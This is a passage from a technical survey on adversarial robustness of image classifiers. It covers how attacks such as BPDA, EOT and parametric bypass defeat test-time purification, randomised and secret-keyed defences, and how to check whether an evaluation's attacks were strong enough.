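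Unrolling failed against Defense-GAN. This defence has a generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into an image. It uses gradient descent to find the z whose image is closest to the input, then classifies G(z). Its designers unrolled the search and attacked with no limit on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, but caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest model and under 5% for the strongest. When an unlimited attack fails, it is a sign of obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling had broken the gradients.

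They tried a change of variables instead. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave any image of the form G(z) as it is, so they looked for an adversarial example among those images by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is small when the classifier makes a mistake. The attacker now differentiates through the generator once and never through the search. Each example took 50,000 iterations, which ran in under a minute, and the average distortion was 1.46 times what the undefended classifier required. These examples did not fool the real defence, because its search is imperfect and moved them away from where they started. BPDA did fool it, on about 45% of images. The DIP-generated adversarial image considered in the previous section uses the same change of variables, and it too could fail if the defender's fit does not reproduce the image closely enough.

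### Implicit differentiation

If the defender runs the optimisation until it converges, the attacker can ignore the path it took. At the minimum the gradient of the objective is zero:

∇_w D(ω(x), x) = 0.

This holds for every image, so both sides have the same derivative with respect to x. Differentiating and rearranging gives

dω/dx = −(∂²D/∂w²)⁻¹ ∂²D/∂w∂x.

This calculation, called implicit differentiation, needs only the equation that ω satisfies, not an explicit formula for ω. It does not store the intermediate steps of the optimisation. An iterative solver can find the required vector from products of the matrix with other vectors, so the attacker does not have to invert the matrix. The method suits networks whose layers are defined as the solution of an equation, provided that solution is computed accurately.

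Implicit differentiation is poorly suited to DIP defences, because they deliberately stop the fit before the gradient of the objective reaches zero. The formula therefore describes weights that the fit has not reached. If the fit did converge, it would reproduce the received image, including the perturbation, and the derivative of its output with respect to that image would be the identity. Perfect implicit differentiation would then give the attacker the same gradient as the simplest BPDA substitute, which treats the defence as the identity.

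Overparameterisation causes a second problem. When a network has more weights than the image has values, many different sets of weights give the same output. The matrix ∂²D/∂w² then has directions of zero curvature and no inverse. There are infinitely many minima, and the one the optimisation finds depends on its starting point, which does not appear in the formula.

A possible repair is to add a constant μ to every curvature before inverting. For gradient descent on a quadratic objective, setting μ = 1/(ηK) roughly imitates stopping after K steps. For a real network, the right μ would have to be found by trial and error.

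### A worked example

A purifier with two numbers in place of an image shows how these methods differ. The defender fits each number by taking K steps of gradient descent from zero on

½λ(w − x)².

Each step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap between w and x, so after K steps

w_K = (1 − (1 − ηλ)^K) x.

Let η = 0.1 and K = 10. The first number, with λ = 1, represents the broad outlines of a picture, which a DIP network fits quickly, and its derivative is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651. The second, with λ = 0.05, represents fine detail. Its derivative is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 0.049, so the purifier removes about 95% of any perturbation an attacker adds there.

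A linear classifier with weights (1, 1) adds the two purified numbers and classifies by the sign of the sum. The true gradient of its score is (0.651, 0.049). BPDA with the identity gives (1, 1), which greatly overstates the effect of the second number. Under an ℓ∞ budget this makes no difference, because the attacker uses only the signs and moves both numbers by ε either way. Under an ℓ2 budget, an attacker using the identity splits a fixed length equally between the two numbers and achieves about 76% of the best possible effect. The table compares BPDA with the identity to other ways of obtaining the gradient.

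| Method | Gradient | Share of best ℓ2 effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling all 10 steps | (0.651, 0.049) | 100% |
| Unrolling only 5 steps | (0.410, 0.025) | over 99.9% |
| Implicit differentiation | (1, 1) | 76% |
| Implicit differentiation with μ = 1 | (0.500, 0.048) | over 99.9% |
| Identity | (1, 1) | 76% |

Implicit differentiation does no better than the identity because the converged solution is w = x for both numbers, whatever λ is. Unrolling half of the run gives gradients that are too small but point in almost exactly the right direction, and a step of fixed length depends only on the direction.

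The purifier can also make the classifier in this example more robust, for reasons unrelated to hiding the gradient. For a clean input of (1, 0), where all the useful information is in the first number, the ℓ∞ budget an attacker needs to change the answer rises from 0.5 without the purifier to 0.93 with it, even when the attacker uses the exact gradient. For a clean input of (0, 1), the useful information is in the second number, which the purifier suppresses, and a budget of only 0.07 is enough. Whether such a defence helps therefore depends on which parts of the image the classifier relies on.

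### Substitutes for the backward pass

The identity can do worse than 76%. If the classifier's weights are (1, 3.65), it achieves only 51% of the best effect under the ℓ2 budget, and even less if the purifier suppresses the second number more strongly. A real classifier may depend heavily on fine detail that a DIP network removes, and an attacker who uses the identity then wastes much of the budget on that detail. Real purifiers also mix neighbouring pixels, so the identity can get the gradient's signs wrong and weaken ℓ∞ attacks too.

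Some designers have tried to build filters that the identity approximates poorly. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) argues for random filters whose output g(x) is far from x. After 50 rounds of BPDA, the classifier's accuracy was below 5% with five of the six earlier filters in the comparison, while three combinations with random operations resisted the attack well. This is good evidence that BPDA with the identity is a poor attack on those combinations, but weak evidence that they are robust, because an attacker can choose a different substitute.

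An attacker can instead run the real optimisation, treat its result as a constant and differentiate only what remains. This keeps ∂g/∂x from the chain rule and drops the part that contains dω/dx. Croce and colleagues did this to the defence that corrects a network's activations, computing the gradient of the final pass through the network with the corrections held fixed. With the same 20 steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 9.5%, compared with 34.5% when the attack ignored the defence. An attacker could try the same on RIDE, whose network takes the image as an input. Against a plain DIP defence the gradient would be zero, because the network takes fixed random numbers as input and depends on the image only through the fitted weights.

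For a purifier that alters the image in several steps, the attacker can average the classifier's gradient over the images it passes through:

(1/K) Σₖ ∇f, taken at each intermediate image xₖ.

The identity uses only the last of these images. Croce and colleagues used the average against a purifier that adjusts an image until the classifier gives similar answers to two altered copies of it. They reasoned that pushing every intermediate image towards a wrong answer would make the attack more effective, and after 1,000 iterations almost none of the claimed robustness remained. They do not report how much of this drop came from the averaging and how much from the large number of iterations. With a DIP defence, the early reconstructions are hardly recognisable, so averaging over the later ones would probably work better for an attacker.

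An attacker using BPDA can also design the substitute for a particular defence. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros by comparing it with a series of thresholds. The encoding's derivative is zero wherever it exists, so Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by replacing each hard threshold with a sloping ramp in the backward pass, while keeping the real encoding in the forward pass. When no suitable formula is available, an attacker can train a network to imitate the purifier and use that network's derivative. The attacker must run the defence many times to collect training examples, and a network that closely reproduces the purifier's outputs may still have quite different gradients.

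Shortening the defence during the attack saves time and can give better gradients. The Hedge Defense takes 20 gradient steps before it classifies an image. Croce and colleagues computed perturbations against a 5-step version, using BPDA and averaging four random runs, and tested them on the full defence. With one robust classifier, accuracy was 61.1% on these perturbations, compared with 65.9% on perturbations computed with the defence switched off.

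*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) reports less success with a similar attack. Its defence also takes N gradient steps on each image, and BPDA finds adversarial examples when N is small. Attacks computed on a version with N of at most 3 did not carry over well to the full defence, which the paper attributes to the two versions having differently distributed adversarial examples. But the short version was a separately trained model, so the classifier changed along with the number of steps. The Hedge Defense test is a fairer trial of attacking through a shortened defence because it kept the same classifier throughout.

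If every gradient fails, the attacker can use decision-based attacks such as RayS and HopSkipJump, which need neither gradients nor accurate confidence scores. One defence in Croce and colleagues' study raises the classifier's confidence in whatever answer it already favours. Accuracy under RayS was the same with and without this defence, which showed that it changed the scores but not the decisions. However, a randomised defence can return inconsistent labels near the decision boundary, so it is weak evidence of robustness if a decision-based attack fails after a few thousand queries.

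### Checking whether an attack was strong enough

No single substitute works for every defence, so an evaluation has to try several and show that the attacks were capable of succeeding. Croce and colleagues extended an earlier set of guidelines with steps for defences that optimise at test time:

1. Transfer attacks from the underlying static classifier, and try other robust models as the source.
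2. Compare the defended and undefended classifiers under black-box attacks, including one that uses scores, such as Square Attack, and one that uses only labels, such as RayS.
3. Where possible, run APGD on the complete defence, with several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients fail, combine APGD with BPDA and try different substitutes for the backward pass.
5. If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random seed at each step of the attack.
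6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it does more damage than the attacks that ignore it.

Two of the nine defences had failed the last check in their original papers, because the adaptive attack was no stronger than a transferred one. The designers should then have improved the attack.

The first step can overstate robustness if it uses AutoAttack's output, because AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it fails. It also stops increasing the loss once it has caused an error, which leaves its successful perturbations close to the decision boundary and less likely to transfer. For one defence in the study, transferring AutoAttack's output gave 60.9% accuracy, apparently 7 points better than the static classifier. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred the highest-loss images from APGD, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly worse than with no defence.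 AutoAttack's version for randomised models is not dependable either. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) points to cases where it was weaker than the standard version, and uses PGD with exact gradients and EOT instead.

Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack the evaluator has run. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack overstates robustness, because different attacks may succeed on different images. With a random defence, however, the recommended rule can understate robustness if the evaluator counts every lucky draw as a success. Du and colleagues therefore save the adversarial images and test them again on new runs of the purifier.

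Even after many attacks have failed, it is unclear whether no adversarial example exists or the attacks missed it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test that rules out the first explanation. The evaluator takes a clean image and draws random points around it, some well inside the perturbation budget and some on its edge. The evaluator passes these points through the defended network up to its last layer, then trains a new last layer to tell the inner points from the edge points. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for the new two-class model. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this model. If the attack finds no adversarial example here, its failure on the original model is not good evidence that the original model is robust.

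An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the attack with a random search that makes about as many attempts, because a test that random search can pass is too easy to be informative. They suggest starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random search still does much worse.

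Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. In one case, the attack found only 4% of the planted examples. The code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

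The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators gave it the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels, so on some images it corrected a mistake. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four of the stronger attacks that did break their defences also scored below 95% on the test, so even those may have overestimated robustness. Passing the test is a minimum requirement and does not prove that an attack is strong enough.

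To apply the test to a per-input defence, the evaluator has to run each point through the purifier before it reaches the new layer, which takes one optimisation per point. If the purifier works well, it may make the inner and edge points so alike that no linear layer can separate them, and the test must then skip that image. If the purifier is random, an example planted during one run may not fool the model on the next. Zimmermann and colleagues advise designers of unusual defences to develop their own version of the test.

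## Random draws and secret seeds

An attacker who has the code of a per-input defence can reproduce its output on any image, unless the output depends on something the code does not contain. This can be randomness that the defence draws anew for every query, or a fixed secret, such as the seed of a random number generator, that the defender uses for every query and never publishes. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposed hiding the transformation itself. Most later designs instead follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public.

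### Fresh randomness

Suppose a defence applies a random transformation T to an image before the classifier f computes its class scores. Averaged over the random draws, the scores are

F(x) = E[f(T(x))].

F is deterministic, even though T is random. *Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore argues that attackers should target F, using enough draws to approximate it well. EOT, which averages gradients over draws, typically uses 10 to 30 of them per step. Fresh randomness multiplies the computation for each gradient by the number of draws, but it does not remove F's adversarial examples.

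Attackers often don't need to average over many draws at each step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five random defences that earlier researchers had broken using EOT with 10 to 1,000 draws per step. They used a single draw per step and adjusted the step size and the number of steps. Their attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, with no more gradient computations than before. Against one defence, they used 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. An iterative attack takes many steps, each with a new draw, so much of the averaging happens across the steps.

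EOT did help against stronger noise. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Gao and colleagues tested it with noise of standard deviation 0.5, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, against two attacks that each used 1,000 gradients and aimed for a chosen wrong class. The attack that took 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for the one that took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

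Defenders can add more randomness, but this also makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. They usually compensate by training the classifier on randomly transformed images until its predictions no longer depend on the draw. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, because the classifier then behaves as if there were no transformation.

They prove this for a simple case in which each input is a single number x. It follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the classifier answers with the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ². Retraining moves the decision threshold from 0 to 1, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. With σ = 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.5, their formulas give these values:

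| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| The same, after retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attack (third column), and on that measure the noise seems to help. But the noise lowers robust accuracy in the usual sense, shown in the last column, until the vote cancels its effect.

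Their experiments followed the same pattern. BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen image transformations in a row, resisted attacks while the classifier was not yet used to the transformations. After the researchers trained the classifier on transformed images, its accuracy on clean images rose above 90% and the attacks almost always succeeded. A defence could avoid this trade-off if its randomness disturbed only adversarial images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concluded from breaking published defences that randomness rarely helps unless the design uses it in a principled way.

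Fresh randomness can help an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If a defence classifies an image correctly with probability p on each draw, the chance that it does so N times in a row is pᴺ. An adversarial image that fails 99% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 submissions. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. Resubmitting an image doesn't help against a deterministic defence, which gives the same answer every time.

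Lucas and colleagues also tested whether defences lose robustness when the noise is the same for every query. Randomised smoothing lost almost none when it used at least five noisy copies. A purifier based on an energy model, a network that scores how realistic an image is, also lost almost none. DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, kept 88% accuracy under APGD with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with only one. Most of the measured robustness therefore came from the denoising. All three figures are probably too high, since Du and colleagues' stronger attack left a similar purifier with much lower accuracy.

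In these tests the attacker could reproduce the fixed noise. Keeping the seed secret would preserve the advantage of consistent answers and prevent the attacker from running the defence exactly.

### LINAC

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, built a defence on this idea and called it Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC). It uses an implicit neural representation (INR), a small network fitted to one image that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The procedure is as follows:

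1. Seed a random number generator with a secret 64-bit number, the private key. The generator sets the network's initial weights and the order in which it will see the pixels.
2. Fit the network Φ to the image x by minimising Σ ‖Φ(p) − x(p)‖² over all pixel positions p.
3. Run the fitted network at every pixel position, but record the activations of a middle layer instead of the output colour.
4. Arrange these activations in the shape of the image and classify the result.

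The network has five hidden layers of 256 units, numbered from zero, and LINAC uses the activations of layer 2. This turns a CIFAR-10 image into a grid of the same height and width with 256 channels instead of three. The fit makes ten passes through the pixels in batches of 32, or 320 steps, and stops while the reconstruction is still inexact. Rusu and colleagues trained a large classifier on these encoded images without adversarial training, and it reached 93.08% accuracy on clean images.

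Every image has to start from the same initial weights, or the classifier cannot learn from the encodings, probably because a network's hidden units have no natural order. If each image started from different weights, a given channel would represent something different every time.

Defences based on the deep image prior try to return a clean picture, whereas LINAC gives the classifier an encoding that an attacker should be unable to compute. The attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and all the weights of the trained classifier, but not the key. Without the key, the attacker cannot use ordinary BPDA, which runs the real defence forwards and approximates only its derivative. Rusu and colleagues claim that LINAC hinders attacks, but do not claim that the classifier is robust.

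### Attacks without the key

The simplest attack is to guess the key. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys and measured the classifier's accuracy on 100 images encoded with each. The mean accuracy was about 30% and the best was 57%, compared with over 93% for the correct key. With only 100 images per key, chance alone would raise the best of 100,000 scores to about 50%, so the best key was probably not much better than the rest. The search covered a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible keys. The test also shows that an attacker with some labelled images would recognise the correct key at once by its accuracy, so the key must be hard to guess.

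An attacker can also choose keys, train surrogate classifiers with them and use adversarial examples made against these surrogates to attack the LINAC classifier. The table gives the LINAC classifier's accuracy under this attack and others. For each source of adversarial examples, Rusu and colleagues used AutoAttack, two versions of PGD and Square Attack, and counted an image as safe only if all four attacks failed on it.

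| Source of the adversarial examples | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten LINAC surrogates with attacker-chosen keys | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| BPDA on ten reconstruction surrogates | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| Undefended classifier | 81.91% | 86.06% |
| Classifier adversarially trained for ℓ∞ | 54.97% | 79.42% |
| Classifier adversarially trained for ℓ2 | 39.20% | 71.92% |
| All 23 sources above combined | 37.04% | 68.41% |
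| Parametric bypass | 35.32% | 61.23% |

Attacks transferred poorly from surrogates with the wrong keys, which suggests that the classifier's decision boundaries depend on the key. Reconstruction surrogates worked better. In these, the attacker changes LINAC to return the network's output colours instead of its hidden activations. The colours approximate the original image whatever the key, so BPDA can treat the encoding as the identity. One such surrogate reduced accuracy to between 62% and 65%, and ten together reduced it to 51.17%.

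The most effective single source in the transfer tests was a publicly available third-party classifier, adversarially trained for ℓ2 perturbations. An attacker could use it without knowing that LINAC existed and still bring accuracy to within four percentage points of the level reached by the best tailored ℓ∞ attack. Testing only with AutoAttack transferred from the undefended classifier would have made the defence look much stronger, because that attack left accuracy at 92.77%, almost the same as on clean images.

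### The parametric bypass attack

The last row of the table comes from an attack that Rusu and colleagues designed for keyed defences. It makes use of the trained classifier, whose weights the attacker knows. These weights expect encoded images, so the attacker looks for any function that turns ordinary images into something the classifier can read. If θ̂ denotes the classifier's frozen weights and h_ψ a small network with parameters ψ, the attacker solves

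ψ* = argmin over ψ of E[ L(f_θ̂(h_ψ(x)), y) ],

where the average is over training images x and their labels y. This is ordinary training, except that only ψ changes. The attacker never needs to run LINAC or see an encoded image. Once h is trained, f_θ̂(h_ψ*(x)) is an ordinary differentiable network, and the attacker computes adversarial examples on it and sends them to the real defence.

For LINAC, h was a single convolutional layer with about 7,000 parameters. The bypass classifier scored 95.35% on clean test images, more than the defended classifier, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. So the trained weights alone are not robust, and any protection has to come from the encoding in front of them. When Rusu and colleagues sent the same adversarial examples through the real encoding, LINAC still classified 35.32% of the test images correctly.

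It is unclear how much of that remainder is real robustness. The encoding may suppress some perturbations, or the bypass may imitate the encoding badly. Plots of the decision boundaries give some support to the second explanation, because the bypass classifier's boundaries are much smoother than the defended classifier's. The true figure is also likely to be lower, since an image that survived the bypass attack may not have survived the 23 transfer sources, and the paper does not combine the two results.

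LINAC's 35.32% accuracy under attack is low even at face value. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network achieves 44.04% at the same perturbation budget against attackers who know everything about it, and the best static model on RobustBench achieves about twice LINAC's accuracy. LINAC does better under ℓ2 attacks, but those figures depend just as much on the attacker not having the key.

The bypass attack did far more damage to Block Pixel Shuffle, which AprilPyone and Kiya proposed in 2021. That defence divides an image into blocks, such as 4 × 4 pixels, and rearranges the pixels in every block according to a secret permutation. There are about 2 × 10¹³ ways to arrange 16 pixels, too many to try one by one on a classifier. But shuffling is a linear operation, so a single linear layer can learn to undo its effect through gradient descent. An attacker could in effect recover the key from the classifier's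 weights, because they were trained on one particular arrangement of pixels. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% in both norms, whereas transfer attacks had left it at 69% in ℓ2, which could easily have been mistaken for robustness.

### What the key protects

LINAC's secret key and its fit to each image are not enough to make it resist attacks. Rusu and colleagues tested a version that returned the reconstructed colours after 100 passes through the pixels instead of ten. It still fitted a new network to each image from a secret seed, and its clean accuracy was 96.91%, but it had no robustness. After 100 passes, the reconstruction is so precise that the output is nearly the same as the input whatever the key, so an attacker can ignore the key and use BPDA with the identity function.

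The protection must therefore come from using hidden activations, stopping early or both, and this test changed the two together. In separate tests with PGD transferred from the ℓ2-trained classifier, using a later hidden layer made little difference to ℓ∞ robustness. Extending the fit from 10 to 50 passes lowered ℓ∞ robustness from 44.06% to 35.90%, although accuracy under ℓ2 attack rose slightly. These tests measure how well ordinary adversarial examples transfer to LINAC, not how hard the encoding is to imitate without the key.

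The most informative missing experiment is an attack that uses the key. Neither the main paper nor its appendices report one, so they do not show how much the accuracy depends on keeping the key secret. Anyone could now run this attack, because Rusu and colleagues released the classifier and printed its key. They generated the key by seeding a standard random number generator with 42, a very common choice among programmers. In a real deployment, this would be a serious weakness because an attacker would try popular seeds first.

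To an attacker who has the key, LINAC is a deterministic calculation of 320 steps, so the methods of the previous section apply. Its network has about 270,000 weights, so saving the state of the fit at every step would take about 1 GB, and unrolling all 320 steps should be feasible. The attacker could also run the real encoding forwards and use the trained bypass for the derivative. Neither attack on LINAC appears to have been published.

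The assumption that attackers see no outputs matters just as much. Every attack in the table computes its adversarial examples on a substitute model, even Square Attack, which normally queries its target. Someone attacking a deployed classifier could often submit images and read the labels. A decision-based attack such as RayS needs only those labels and works the same way with or without the key. It would be easier against LINAC, which returns consistent labels, than against a defence that uses fresh noise.

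### Later keyed defences

One response to the bypass attack is to keep more of the classifier secret. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) start from a public ImageNet classifier and retrain only its first and last layers on images whose pixels are shuffled with a secret key. They keep both the key and the new layers secret. The defence can use several sets of layers, each with its own key, and pick one at random for each query, which combines a fixed secret with fresh randomness.

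With one key, clean accuracy fell from 80.15% to 71.98%. Accuracy was 64.74% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack examples computed on the public classifier, and 70.65% when the attacker retrained the layers with a guessed key. In another test, the attacker trained five sets of layers and averaged over them with EOT, and this attack succeeded on 14.77% of images. AutoAttack transfers poorly, as the LINAC results show, so these figures may greatly overstate the defence's robustness. MaungMaung and colleagues call for further tests against adaptive attacks.

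*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes a stronger transformation for file data. It encrypts the input in 16-byte blocks with AES, a standard cipher, before the model reads it, and the defender can vary the number of encryption rounds. This choice is difficult because a good cipher turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs, but a classifier can generalise only if similar inputs stay similar in some way. Full encryption may therefore leave the classifier little to learn from, although a weaker transformation such as pixel shuffling preserves so much structure that an attacker can learn it.

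*SPRINT* (2025), a keyed method for identifying which generator produced an image, states that its security depends on attackers being unable to query the deployed detector. It treats optimising against the detector with its true key as a compromise of the secret, and a system that relies on one shared secret fails entirely if that secret leaks.

In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), Kaul, Babar and colleagues use a secret to detect adversarial images rather than to classify them correctly. They scale each colour value to a whole number, then round it down or up to a neighbouring prime according to a secret bit for that value, so 38 becomes either 37 or 41. The detector compares the image's nearest neighbours in this rounded space with its neighbours in the feature space of an ordinary network. Kaul and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions about distances in the two spaces,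 adversarial images produce a larger mismatch than clean ones.

The secret bits may offer less protection than they seem to. With colours scaled to 10,000 levels, one of the settings discussed in the paper, consecutive primes are at most 36 apart, so rounding in either direction changes a colour by less than one level on the usual 255-point scale. An attacker without the bits can predict the whole rounded image to that accuracy. Whether this is enough to evade the detector depends on how sensitive its comparison of neighbours is to such small errors.

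### Computational hardness

Keyed defences are based on the idea that adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to find. Modern encryption is similar, since an attacker could break it by trying every key, but only with unlimited computing power. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that adversarial examples for a classifier can also be too hard to find. Rusu and colleagues cite this result to support their approach.

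The construction takes any classifier h with a small error rate α on clean inputs and changes the task so that each input x comes with a digital signature σ and a public key for checking it. The signature is a short string that only the holder of a private signing key can produce. An error-correcting code protects the public key, so an attacker would have to change many bits to replace it. The new classifier returns h(x) if the signature is valid, and otherwise returns a special symbol meaning "tampered".

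An attacker who alters x must forge a matching signature, which no efficient algorithm can do if the signature scheme is secure. The attacker's success rate therefore stays at about α, even if the attacker can query the classifier. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find an adversarial x′ and try every possible signature until one fits. Adversarial examples therefore exist close to the original input, but finding them requires breaking the signature scheme. Garg and colleagues also give a version for a specially designed task in which the classifier must always return a label. Efficient attackers almost never succeed in this version, but unlimited ones make the classifier no better than a coin toss.

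This proves that hardness can protect some classifier on some task, but it proves nothing about LINAC. Ordinary photographs don't carry signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave image classification as an open question. Their proof shows that any efficient attack would also break a signature scheme, and nobody has given a comparable argument that attacking LINAC would solve a problem believed to be hard. LINAC's classifier also depends on a secret that it must use for every query, whereas in the signature construction whoever produces the input holds the signing key, and the classifier needs no secret, so its designers can publish everything about it.

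Other theoretical results are less encouraging for defenders. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2019), Mahloujifar and Mahmoody studied inputs made of statistically independent parts and measured distance by the number of parts changed. An efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of the parts, so computational hardness gives no protection in this setting. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues showed in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2019) that hardness can also obstruct the defender. They constructed two classification tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one.

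## Estimating the clean image with a generative model

The networks in RIDE and LINAC learn from a single image, the one that has just arrived. Other purifiers use a generative model that the defender has already trained on many clean images, so they start with an estimate of what a natural picture looks like. Given a received image x, the defender looks for an image u that is close to x and also likely under the model:

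minimise d(u, x) − λ log p(u) over u.

Here d measures the distance between two images, p(u) is the probability that the model gives to u, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The defender hopes that the perturbation has moved the image away from the likely ones, so that the search will move it back. But the closest likely image may belong to the wrong class, in which case even a perfect search gives the wrong answer.

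### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses the generator G of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The defence searches for the image G(z) closest to x and classifies the closest one it finds, so it considers only images that G can produce. Gradient descent on z can get stuck in a poor solution, so the defence takes L steps from each of R random starting points (L = 200 and R = 10 in the main tests). More restarts improved accuracy considerably. More steps helped on clean images, but beyond a certain number they lowered accuracy under attack because the search began to reproduce the perturbation. A deep image prior has the same problem when it is fitted for too long.

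On MNIST, one classifier scored 99.7% on clean images. With the defence, it scored 98.8% under a white-box FGSM attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large change, and 98.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this to the attacker having to unroll all L steps of the search. Accuracy under FGSM was 94.7% with 25 steps instead of 200, and they concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust. However, accuracy would also rise if a longer search only made the gradient less useful to the attacker.

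Their own results support the second explanation, because black-box attacks lowered accuracy more than a white-box attack did, which is a sign of obfuscated gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the same classifier kept 87.9% accuracy under white-box FGSM. When the perturbations came from a substitute model, which the attacker had trained without access to the classifier or the defence, accuracy was 58.6% or 47.9%, depending on the substitute. The perturbation budget was 0.3 in both tests.

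Athalye and colleagues' BPDA attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55% with an ℓ2 distortion, normalised by the number of pixels, of 0.005.

### PixelDefend and analysis by synthesis

PixelDefend uses a generative model that, unlike a GAN, gives the probability of an image. The model predicts the probability of each colour value from the values before it, and the product of these probabilities is p(u) for the whole image. The defence goes through the received image in the same order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a set distance of the original, given the values it has already chosen.

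The limit keeps the picture recognisable, but it also keeps the purifier close to the identity function, where the simplest form of BPDA works best. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with perturbations of up to about 8/255.

Analysis by synthesis, which Schott and colleagues developed for MNIST, uses one generative model per digit instead of a separate classifier. For each class y, it searches for the latent code z, a list of numbers like the one G takes, that best explains the received image. It then chooses the class with the highest estimated likelihood p(x | y). To change the answer, an attacker has to make the image more likely under a wrong class's model than under the right one's. This is a more natural obstacle than a broken gradient, but it depends on having a good model of every class, which is much easier for handwritten digits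 than for colour photographs.

### Denoising as sampling

Later purifiers mostly use score-based or diffusion models. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls them a natural choice because of their success in generating images. Both work with the score, the gradient of log p with respect to the pixels, which is the direction in which an image becomes more likely. A network learns it by removing noise. If D(v, σ) is the best possible denoiser for an image v that contains Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then

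D(v, σ) = v + σ² ∇ log p_σ(v),

where p_σ is the distribution of natural images with that much noise added. The change that the denoiser makes to the image therefore points along the score.

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, add noise to the received image and then take ten steps along an estimated score s:

u₀ = x + ξ, uᵢ = uᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ₋₁ s(uᵢ₋₁).

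The defence chooses the step sizes α as it goes. It repeats the whole process ten times with fresh noise ξ and averages the classifier's predictions. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), uses a diffusion model in a similar way. It mixes the image with noise,

u_K = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ξ,

and runs K denoising steps back to a clean picture, usually adding a little new noise at each step. A smaller value of a means more noise.

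The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation. Yoon and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times a budget of 8/255, so the perturbation is hard to see in any single pixel but much less hidden in the image as a whole. If every one of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The noise along the perturbation's direction still has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the perturbation shifts the noisy image by about seven standard deviations. A network that combines all the pixels could still respond to this shift, and whether the perturbation survives depends on the denoiser.

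More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the picture. *DiffAttack* reports that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls as noise increases, and that robust accuracy is highest at a moderate noise level.

These purifiers draw a sample and do not search for a minimum. DiffPure's output is one plausible clean image among many, and another run gives a different one. This has three consequences for an attacker's gradient. No equation says that the gradient of some objective is zero at the output, so implicit differentiation does not apply. But once the noise is fixed, the output is an ordinary calculation, and its derivative is

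du/dx = √a · J₁ J₂ ⋯ J_K,

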